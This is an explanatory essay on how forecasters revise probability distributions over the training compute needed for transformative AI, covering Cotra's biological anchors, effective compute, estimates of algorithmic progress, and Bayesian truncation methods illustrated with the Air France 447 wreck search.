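# Updating estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI as larger models arrive

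## What a compute-requirement distribution says and how evidence revises it

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it does a task well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so some forecasters ask how large a run would have to be to produce transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

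Forecasters are trying to estimate a compute threshold, the smallest amount of training compute that would suffice for a stated capability, given a stated level of algorithms. Nobody can observe the threshold for transformative AI before some model crosses it, so a forecaster can express their uncertainty as a compute-requirement distribution, a probability distribution over where the threshold lies. If 30 percent of the probability lies below 1e30 FLOP (10 to the power 30 operations), the forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a training run of that size would be enough.

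The candidate amounts differ so much that these distributions almost always use a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP, while some estimates for TAI reach 1e41. On an ordinary scale ending at 1e41, everything below 1e39 would fit into the leftmost one percent. The logarithmic scale also suits forecasters because they multiply several uncertain factors, and a tenfold error in any factor moves the estimate by one step.

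Compute is only one ingredient of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, argues for focusing on compute partly because it has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. It adds that many methods now in use are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute to run them on. But Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* notes that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model huge numbers of tries at the task that matters, which may be prohibitively difficult even when the developer can afford the compute.

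### Bayes' rule for a threshold

Call the threshold T and some new observation E. Bayes' rule gives the revised distribution:

P(T | E) ∝ P(T) × P(E | T)

The new probability of each possible threshold is proportional to its old probability times P(E | T), the probability of the observation if that threshold were the true one. The forecaster then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one. Only the relative sizes of P(E | T) matter. The ratio of its values under two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds. Even a striking observation leaves the distribution unchanged if it is equally probable wherever the threshold lies.

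When a large model falls short of TAI, probability shifts toward higher compute requirements, because that result is less likely if the requirement is below the compute the model used than if it is above. Probability shifts toward lower requirements when a model does more than forecasters expected, if that performance would have been more likely under a low requirement than under a high one.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20 percent to thresholds below 1e26 FLOP, 50 percent to those between 1e26 and 1e32, and 30 percent to those above. A developer then trains a model with 1e26 FLOP, and it is not transformative. If the threshold were below 1e26, this failure would be surprising but possible, since the developer might have trained the model badly or on the wrong task, so the forecaster gives it a probability of 0.1. If the threshold were higher, failure would be certain. Multiplying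 each range's initial probability by the probability of failure gives 0.02, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.82, gives updated probabilities of about 2, 61 and 37 percent. The odds between the two upper ranges are still five to three, because failure was equally probable under both.

### Cotra's report and its training formula

Cotra (2020) built a distribution of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. She defined TAI as AI that would speed up economic growth tenfold, and estimated the compute needed to train a single model that would do this once people ran many copies of it. She released the draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

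In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Cotra why she had not simply extrapolated from what AI could do in past decades. She answered that nobody agrees on which measure of progress to extrapolate. One person looks at the share of jobs that machines have automated and concludes that TAI is a thousand years away, while another looks at progress in vision, language and motor control and concludes that it is nearly here. The human brain offers a more measurable starting point. Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil had also used it, but mostly to estimate when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap. Cotra added the compute needed to find, through training, the program that such a computer should run.

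Her distribution is conditional on the algorithms and model designs of 2020, with a few years of effort to apply them. Better algorithms lower the threshold, so a distribution for any later year would put more probability on small amounts of compute. For most of her hypotheses she calculates the requirement with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model means reading three or four words. D is the number of data points that training requires. Cotra assumes that D grows as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and α is around 0.8.

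The effective horizon length, H, is how much experience, in subjective time, the model needs for each data point it learns from. Cotra gave Filan several examples of what could count as a data point. For a language model, it may be a single word, because each prediction can be scored immediately. For a StarCraft player, it may be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss, and for a mathematics student, it may be an hour spent on a hard problem before looking up the answer. In the extreme case, it is an animal's whole life, by the end of which the animal has either reproduced or not.

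She applies the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. With K at 1,700, a model with that many parameters needs about 6.5e10 data points. Multiplying the data points by the horizon and the FLOP per subjective second gives roughly 2e25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second, the same model would need 1/3,600 as much compute.

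The horizon of a task can be much shorter than the task itself. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has had a million tries at writing a good next sentence. It may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step, without a million tries at entire essays. Cotra cites the system that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

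The formula makes data requirements strictly proportional to H, and Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, put a version of that assumption to the test. Their agent learned to label handwritten digits by trial and error. They varied the number of steps, h, over which the training algorithm spread the credit for each reward, from 1 to 256, and counted how many attempts the agent needed to reach 99 percent accuracy. Theory led them to expect noise in the learning signal of the form

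Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is noise inherent in the task and Π × (h + 1/h − 2) is noise from crediting the wrong actions, which vanishes at h = 1. The number of attempts should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount that grows in proportion to h, and the results followed that pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and large models. Proportionality is thus a fair approximation once horizons are long; at short ones it overstates how much a longer horizon costs. The experiment was a toy, however. Each digit was independent of the last, so the agent never had to explore in order to find a reward, and a real task with rare feedback could need much more data than this result suggests.

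The estimate of the exponent α has held up less well. In a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that she had based the value of 0.8 largely on a 2020 study of language models, and that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters.

### The six biological anchors

A biological anchor is an amount of computation taken from biology and used as a first guess at the threshold. Cotra uses six hypotheses built on such anchors, each with its own distribution.

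| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e27 |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, horizon of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 1e31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 |
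| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 |

The lifetime hypothesis starts from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second, or 1e24 FLOP over the billion seconds it takes to grow up and reach full productivity. Cotra sets the median about three orders of magnitude higher, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. Part of her reason is that machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. People may also be born with abilities that a model would have to acquire, such as an intuitive grasp of faces or physics.

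For the three neural-network hypotheses, Cotra assumes a model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. This is ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. At the ratio of computation to parameters typical of 2020 models, it implies about 3e14 parameters. The three hypotheses differ only in the horizon, which accounts for a spread of seven orders of magnitude and which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

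The argument for a long horizon assumes that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training methods fall far short of that, so developers would need to train a model to be a good learner, and evolution selected good learners over generations that lasted months or years. The argument for a short horizon is that people can reward a model immediately for behaviour they expect to help later, long reasoning breaks down into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Several researchers told Cotra it was plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training compute, which would favour a short horizon. Karnofsky reports that reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, and that some thought it too conservative.

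Under the genome hypothesis, the horizon is long but the model has only about 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model. She found the number more useful as a guess at how much of a larger model's learning must happen over long horizons.

The evolution estimate multiplies the roughly 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by about 1e25 FLOP per second, the total for all animals alive at a typical moment, most of them as simple as a nematode worm. Epoch AI's comparison puts the result about 17 orders of magnitude above the training compute of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. Cotra also assigned about a 10 percent probability to even this amount not being enough. She thought a much higher probability would be hard to defend, because AlphaStar had used less computation than evolution performed in one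 second and was clearly more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

### From six hypotheses to one distribution

The overall distribution is a mixture. Cotra gives each hypothesis a weight, the probability that it is the right one, and adds up the weighted distributions:

P(T) = w₁P₁(T) + w₂P₂(T) + … + w₆P₆(T) + the share beyond all six

The result spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part and drew most of the criticism. Equal weights gave a similar median date for TAI and a similar probability that it arrives within 30 years, but quite different probabilities for the first five or ten years. Those early probabilities depend on the low end of the distribution, which newly trained models also test first.

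One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that the framework requires few assumptions. Even someone who believes that data, not compute, is the bottleneck can use it by placing most of the probability on very high compute thresholds. This flexibility lets people who disagree state their views in the same terms, but it also makes the framework itself almost impossible to refute by observation. Evidence can only count for or against the particular distributions people choose.

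It does so at two levels. Within each hypothesis, Bayes' rule reshapes the distribution over thresholds as in the invented example above. Between hypotheses, it multiplies each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation:

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × P(E | hypothesis i)

A run of 1e26 FLOP that does not produce transformative AI is therefore strong evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, which puts much of its probability near or below that amount, but very little evidence against the evolution hypothesis. A full update changes the weights on the hypotheses as well as the individual distributions. Cotra had to make both adjustments before she published, because her lifetime distribution gave substantial probability to compute requirements that AlphaStar had already exceeded.

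## Defining the threshold and measuring how much compute has been tried

Before updating a distribution over compute thresholds, a forecaster has to choose which event the threshold is for and how to measure the compute used in actual training runs. Either choice can change the result by several orders of magnitude.

### Choosing the event

Cotra defines the event as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which at present rates would mean growth of roughly 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also defines the event by its economic effect, and argues against using the more familiar threshold of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense of software that can do everything a person can. This definition of AGI leaves open whether the software must outperform everyone, the top tenth of people or the median person. It also emphasizes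 a single system, although a collection of narrow programs might transform the economy earlier.

Growth also depends on whether companies adopt AI and regulators allow it. Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's framework in 2023 to study how quickly AI would improve near human level, separated ability from adoption. He defines AGI as AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means profitably and with less than a year of work to build the tools and reorganise the workplace. He guessed that AI might go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but that deploying it across nearly the whole economy would take about ten.

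The threshold also depends on which event is being forecast, even when beliefs about AI stay the same. Davidson's median for AGI was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He thought that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would take 10,000 times less compute, which puts his median for that event at 1e32 FLOP.

Other forecasters define the threshold as the automation of most AI research. Davidson expected AI to take over this work before most other work, because there is plenty of code to train on, little of the work involves physical objects, and AI researchers know their own jobs best. Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though the company's models cannot yet design and develop a successor on their own. These models are thus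 well on the way to automating the coding in AI research, but they have not yet automated the research itself and are very far from making the economy grow by 30 percent a year.

A forecaster who had chosen tenfold growth as the event would count these models as failures, which is evidence against low thresholds. If the chosen event were automated research, the models might count as a near miss, which favours thresholds not far above the compute they used. Forecasters need to choose the event before seeing the models, because otherwise they can get either result. A forecaster who later changes the event, as Cotra did in 2022 when she adopted a lower bar for TAI, needs to restate the old distribution for the new event before updating it.

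It also helps to choose an event that outsiders can observe. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR credited AI with 80 percent of the past year's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) puts the share below 50 percent in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a company with faster researchers would also give them more compute for experiments. Anyone who uses automated research as the event should therefore say in advance what public evidence would settle whether it has happened.

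### Converting raw compute into effective compute

Cotra's thresholds assume the algorithms of 2020, but a training run in 2026 uses better ones. To place the run on her scale, a forecaster converts its raw compute, the operations it actually performed, into effective compute, the amount that 2020 algorithms would have needed for the same result:

effective FLOP = raw FLOP × g^t

Here g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year, and t is the number of years since 2020. Each year adds about 0.1 OOM if g is 1.3, 0.5 if g is 3, and 0.8 if g is 6.

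Comparing a training run's raw compute with the 2020 thresholds would understate how much of the distribution developers have tested, because algorithms have improved since then. A forecaster can correct for this by either scaling up the run's compute or shifting the whole distribution down by the same number of orders of magnitude. The two methods give the same answer, and applying both would count the same progress twice.

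### The largest training runs

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as the hardware, the length of the run and the price of using the model. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs were growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run ten times as large as Grok-3 would follow about a year and a half later, in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI also projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The data exclude undisclosed models and do not count further training of an existing model as a new run.

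Later disclosures suggest that outsiders had overestimated the training compute of at least one leading developer. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Willison (2025). In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

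*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification by McCandlish that the figure covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for completing tasks well. Replying to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 1e26. Nesov had earlier estimated the pretraining of the Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP, but now considered about a quarter of that more likely.

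An error of that size, a factor of four, is only 0.6 OOM, which makes little difference on a scale that spans 22 OOM. A forecaster also needs the size of the largest run whose results are known, and Kaplan's statement is about most models, so it puts no upper limit on that run. For models whose abilities people could judge in late 2026, 1e26 FLOP is a reasonable round figure, though the largest runs may have used several times as much. The conversion into effective compute is far less certain.

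### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. Matching AlexNet, a system from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than it had originally, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress in her 2020 report, with a doubling every two to three years, or about 1.3 times a year. She had reason to be cautious, because researchers can find methods that help on one test and nowhere else. Progress on a single narrow task therefore tends to overstate general progress, as Epoch AI later argued.

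The rate also depends on the performance level researchers choose. A calculation in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary about tenfold between an easy level and a difficult one. Old algorithms can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so new algorithms appear to save less.

The usual estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of language models grows about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of more than 200 models. It implies that efficiency doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 22,000-fold gain in total.

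More recent models are harder to compare with old ones, because they soon get nearly everything right on any given test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test gets half the marks. Overlaps between tests let the researchers compare models that had never taken the same one. They then related capability to training compute, F:

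C = k × ln F + b

In this equation k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share the same algorithms and data. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

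Small changes in k make a large difference because k is in the exponent. The first two generations of Llama imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold. The full range of uncertainty is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence for the faster rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the far more capable Claude models of 2026 were each trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. At 1.3 times a year, algorithms would have improved by only about 60 percent between February 2025 and December 2026. The later models may have used several times more compute and still stayed under 1e26, but that is a small increase for such a large gain in ability. Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of capability growth in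 recent years.

How much faster progress has become depends again on what researchers measure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text, has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in the finished models' measured abilities did not speed up as much. A rate of progress calculated from loss could therefore be too high for forecasting an event that concerns useful work.

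### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these rates rest on the assumption that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers displaced after 2017. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for the improvements they had not tested still gave a reduction of less than a hundredfold since 2012, far below 22,000-fold.

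They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The advantage was 352-fold when extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters against data contributed another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The estimate also leaves out improvements in data and everything after 2023.

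If gains do depend on scale, their rate depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues use the example of mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of their network for each word. As training runs grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. For Cotra's distribution, the reference has to be the algorithms of 2020, when transformers had already replaced LSTMs. Without that switch, the 3,360-fold total falls to about tenfold. A forecaster who applies the average rate for 2012 to 2023 to the years after 2020 therefore assumes that an equally important change has happened since. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may be such a change.

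Scale also affects how developers should calculate the gain from one year to the next. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3e25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 1e26 to match the new model, so the gain is a little over threefold. But if the company had used its 2026 algorithms with only 1e25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5e25 to match the result, so the gain would be 2.5-fold.

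Davidson needs the lower figure because he is asking how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing. The higher figure is right for effective compute, which is how much compute the older algorithms would have needed to match a model that actually exists. Multiplying these yearly gains together back to 2020 may still underestimate the total, because the early gains come from smaller models, where the newer algorithms had less of an advantage.

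### How much of the distribution a run has tested

The table converts a run of 1e26 raw FLOP, six years after 2020, at each of the central rates above.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over six years | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | 1.3 | 5 | 5e26 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.68 | 23 | 2e27 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 86 | 9e27 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded | 3 | 730 | 7e28 |
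| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 47,000 | 5e30 |

The results span four OOM for the same run. At Cotra's rate, the run falls just short of 1e27, the median of her lifetime hypothesis. At threefold a year, it passes that median by almost two OOM. At sixfold, it comes close to 1e31, the median of her short-horizon hypothesis, so nearly half of that hypothesis's probability lies within reach of a 2026 training run. The uncertainty also grows every year, which is one reason a misjudged rate can make a forecast so inaccurate.

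A forecaster can assign probabilities to several rates. If they give 50 percent to a rate of 3 and 25 percent each to rates of 1.3 and 6, there is a 75 percent chance that the run exceeded a threshold of 1e28 and a 25 percent chance that it exceeded one of 1e30.

These chances can be used in Bayes' rule. Assume, as in the earlier invented example, that a run above the threshold still fails to produce TAI with probability 0.1, and that a run below it always fails. If the true threshold is 1e28, the overall probability of failure is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.33. If it is 1e30, the probability is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.78. The evidence against a threshold therefore weakens gradually as the threshold rises, whereas a single assumed rate would produce a sudden jump.

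### What training compute leaves out

Even an accurate figure for effective compute would not fully describe what developers have tried. Pretraining loss is a good guide to the first stage of training but does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149.

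If an estimate counts only pretraining compute, the gains from compute used for reinforcement learning look like algorithmic progress. A total that includes reinforcement learning, such as Anthropic's figure of 1e26 operations, avoids this error but adds together two kinds of training that may yield different amounts of capability per operation.

Some of the compute behind a model is used outside its own training run. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and so benefits from the compute used for the larger model. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. Developers also use compute to test ideas and generate training data. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP, but still calls compute perhaps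 the most important resource for AI research (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

Compute spent after training matters too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost substantially more to run. A user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Davidson noted in 2023 that if AGI needed very large training runs, the world would by then have enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing models. With his median estimate of 1e36 FLOP, he thought using this hardware to boost weaker models could bring AGI forward by about five years.

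The training threshold is lower when a model may use more compute at run time. Forecasters can account for this by including a limit on run-time spending in their definition of the event. Davidson's definition does so by requiring the AI to be profitable, which rules out AI that costs more than the professional it replaces.

A training run of a given size may also fall short of the best model that anyone could have trained with that compute. The threshold assumes that developers use the compute well, and Davidson's version allows experts two to five years to experiment. Epoch AI estimates that developers first reached 1e26 FLOP in February 2025, so by December 2026 they had worked at that scale for slightly less than two years. The largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, so they now use about 20 times as much compute as the largest runs of two years earlier, and about 2,000 times as much as those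 of five years earlier. The scale that developers have explored for as long as Davidson allows is therefore 1.3 to 3.3 OOM below the largest run.

This allowance also affects the calculation of effective compute. Cotra and Davidson describe what 2020 algorithms could achieve after a few years of effort, so their thresholds already include improvements that researchers would have found by learning to use those algorithms well. The Chinchilla rule is arguably one of these, because DeepMind published it in 2022 and it changed only the balance between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its value at 3.7-fold for a typical notable model of 2023. Counting it again as algorithmic progress since 2020 would overstate the effective compute of a 2026 run by more than half an OOM.

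## Ruling out lower thresholds when models fall short

After choosing an event and estimating how much effective compute developers have tried, a forecaster can use the fact that the event has not happened to lower the probability of thresholds developers have already passed. The size of the reduction depends on the chance that somebody would have built TAI by now if one of those amounts had been enough.

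### Truncation

The simplest update assumes that this chance is 100 percent. Truncation sets the probability of every threshold up to the tested level, C, to zero and rescales the rest. If the distribution had placed a total probability of M at or below C, then

P(T | E) = 0 for T ≤ C

P(T | E) = P(T) / (1 − M) for T > C

The rescaling multiplies the probability of every remaining threshold by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change. The same factor applies to the probability that no amount of compute would suffice.

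Suppose a forecaster assigns 5 percent probability to each of the 18 orders of magnitude (OOM) from 1e24 to 1e42 FLOP, and the remaining 10 percent to "no amount suffices". The forecaster then learns that no amount up to 1e30 FLOP is enough. (A run of 1e26 raw FLOP in 2026 would test the 1e30 level only if algorithmic efficiency had grown nearly fivefold a year since 2020.) The six excluded OOM held 30 percent of the probability, so the forecaster divides each of the other probabilities by 0.7. The next OOM, from 1e30 to 1e31, rises from 5 to 7.1 percent, and "no amount suffices" rises from 10 to 14.3 percent.

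### Soft truncation

Developers can have enough compute for TAI and still not build it. They may train the wrong kind of model, lack the right data, or never attempt a run of that size. Let u(T) be the probability that TAI would still be missing if the threshold were T. Soft truncation multiplies each threshold's probability by u(T) and rescales:

P(T | E) = P(T) × u(T) / Σ P(t) × u(t)

The sum in the denominator covers all thresholds t, including "no amount suffices". For thresholds above the tested level, u is 1, because nobody could have succeeded with the compute tested. Plain truncation is the special case in which u is 0 for every threshold below the tested level.

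If the probability u that a sufficient level of compute would have gone unused is 0.2, the 30 percent probability below 1e30 shrinks to 6 percent. The total probability is then 76 percent, and rescaling it to 100 percent leaves 7.9 percent below 1e30. The table shows how this result depends on u.

| Probability that a sufficient level would have gone unused | Below 1e30 | 1e30 to 1e31 | No amount suffices |
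|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 0.2 | 7.9% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 10% |

The choice of u makes a large difference to the lower thresholds but little to the higher ones. It matters most for forecasts of the next few years, when a better training method could make the compute developers already have sufficient. A forecaster who has assigned the lower thresholds zero probability cannot update on evidence of such a method, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

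The value of u can also vary by level, because developers have had years to explore the smaller amounts of compute and much less time with the largest. If u is 0.1 for each of the three lowest OOM in the example and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 for the next three, about 10 percent of the probability remains below 1e30. Almost half of that is in the OOM just below 1e30.

### What search teams know about failed searches

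People who search for lost ships and aircraft use the same formula, because a team can pass right over a wreck without detecting it. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and searches that year and the next did not find the wreckage. French accident investigators then asked a group of analysts where it probably lay. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts represented their initial beliefs as 75,000 equally weighted possible locations. For each failed search, they multiplied each location's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights.

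The analysts reduced the weight of any area that sonar had scanned to a tenth of its previous value. An earlier search was harder to judge because the ships had listened for beacons on the two flight recorders, and the crash might have destroyed the beacons. Earlier accidents suggested that a beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, ships passing within range had a 92 percent chance of detecting at least one. If the beacons always survived or failed together, the chance was 72 percent. The analysts settled on 77 percent, so they reduced the weight of the area within range to 23 percent of its previous value.

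The analysts searching for Air France Flight 447 still doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming that both had failed. The next search found the wreck within a week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly and that the second map rated highly probable. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Plain truncation, which rules out everywhere already searched, would have excluded the correct location. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) adds that the successful search also used different technology, since nobody could expect the beacons to be working after so long. Similarly, a new training method could make low compute thresholds plausible again after earlier models have fallen short.

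The analysts made an even larger allowance for the first six days, when aircraft had looked for floating debris and seen none. On their assumptions this was so unlikely that they suspected something had gone wrong with the search, though they did not know what. They gave that possibility a probability of 0.7 and used

u = 0.7 + 0.3 × q

where q is the chance of missing the debris in a search that worked properly. However thorough the flights were, u could not fall below 0.7.

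AI forecasters need a similar floor, because different models can fail for the same reason. Suppose three developers each train a model above the true threshold, and each has a 20 percent chance of failing to produce TAI. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But developers copy one another's methods, and all three may lack the same idea or kind of data. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a shared obstacle, u stays above 0.1 no matter how many more developers try.

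### Why the next step and permanent failure both become more likely

In the 18-OOM example, the failure of models up to 1e30 raised both the chance of success at the next step and the chance that scaling never works. These increases are compatible because ruling out the lower thresholds makes each remaining possibility more likely.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same effect with a missing letter. There is an 80 percent chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. Let L₀ be the initial chance that the letter is in the desk and n the number of drawers. After i empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all is

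Lᵢ = (n − i) × L₀ / (n − i × L₀)

and the chance that it is in the next drawer is

Sᵢ = L₀ / (n − i × L₀)

After four drawers have been opened and found empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80 to 67 percent, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 17 percent. When only one drawer is left to open, both chances are 33 percent.

One can picture the 20 percent chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that nobody can open. The compute example then has 20 drawers, of which 18 are OOM that developers can try and two represent the possibility that no amount of compute suffices. After six failures, 14 drawers remain, so the chance that the next OOM is enough is 1 in 14, and the chance that no amount suffices is 2 in 14.

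| Amounts excluded | Next OOM suffices | Some larger amount suffices | No amount suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Up to 1e30 | 7.1% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Up to 1e36 | 12.5% | 75% | 25% |
| Up to 1e41 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Someone who expects scaling to work and someone who doubts it can therefore both cite the same failure. The doubter can't claim much from it, though, because a millionfold increase in compute without success raises the probability that no amount of compute is enough only from 10 to 14.3 percent.

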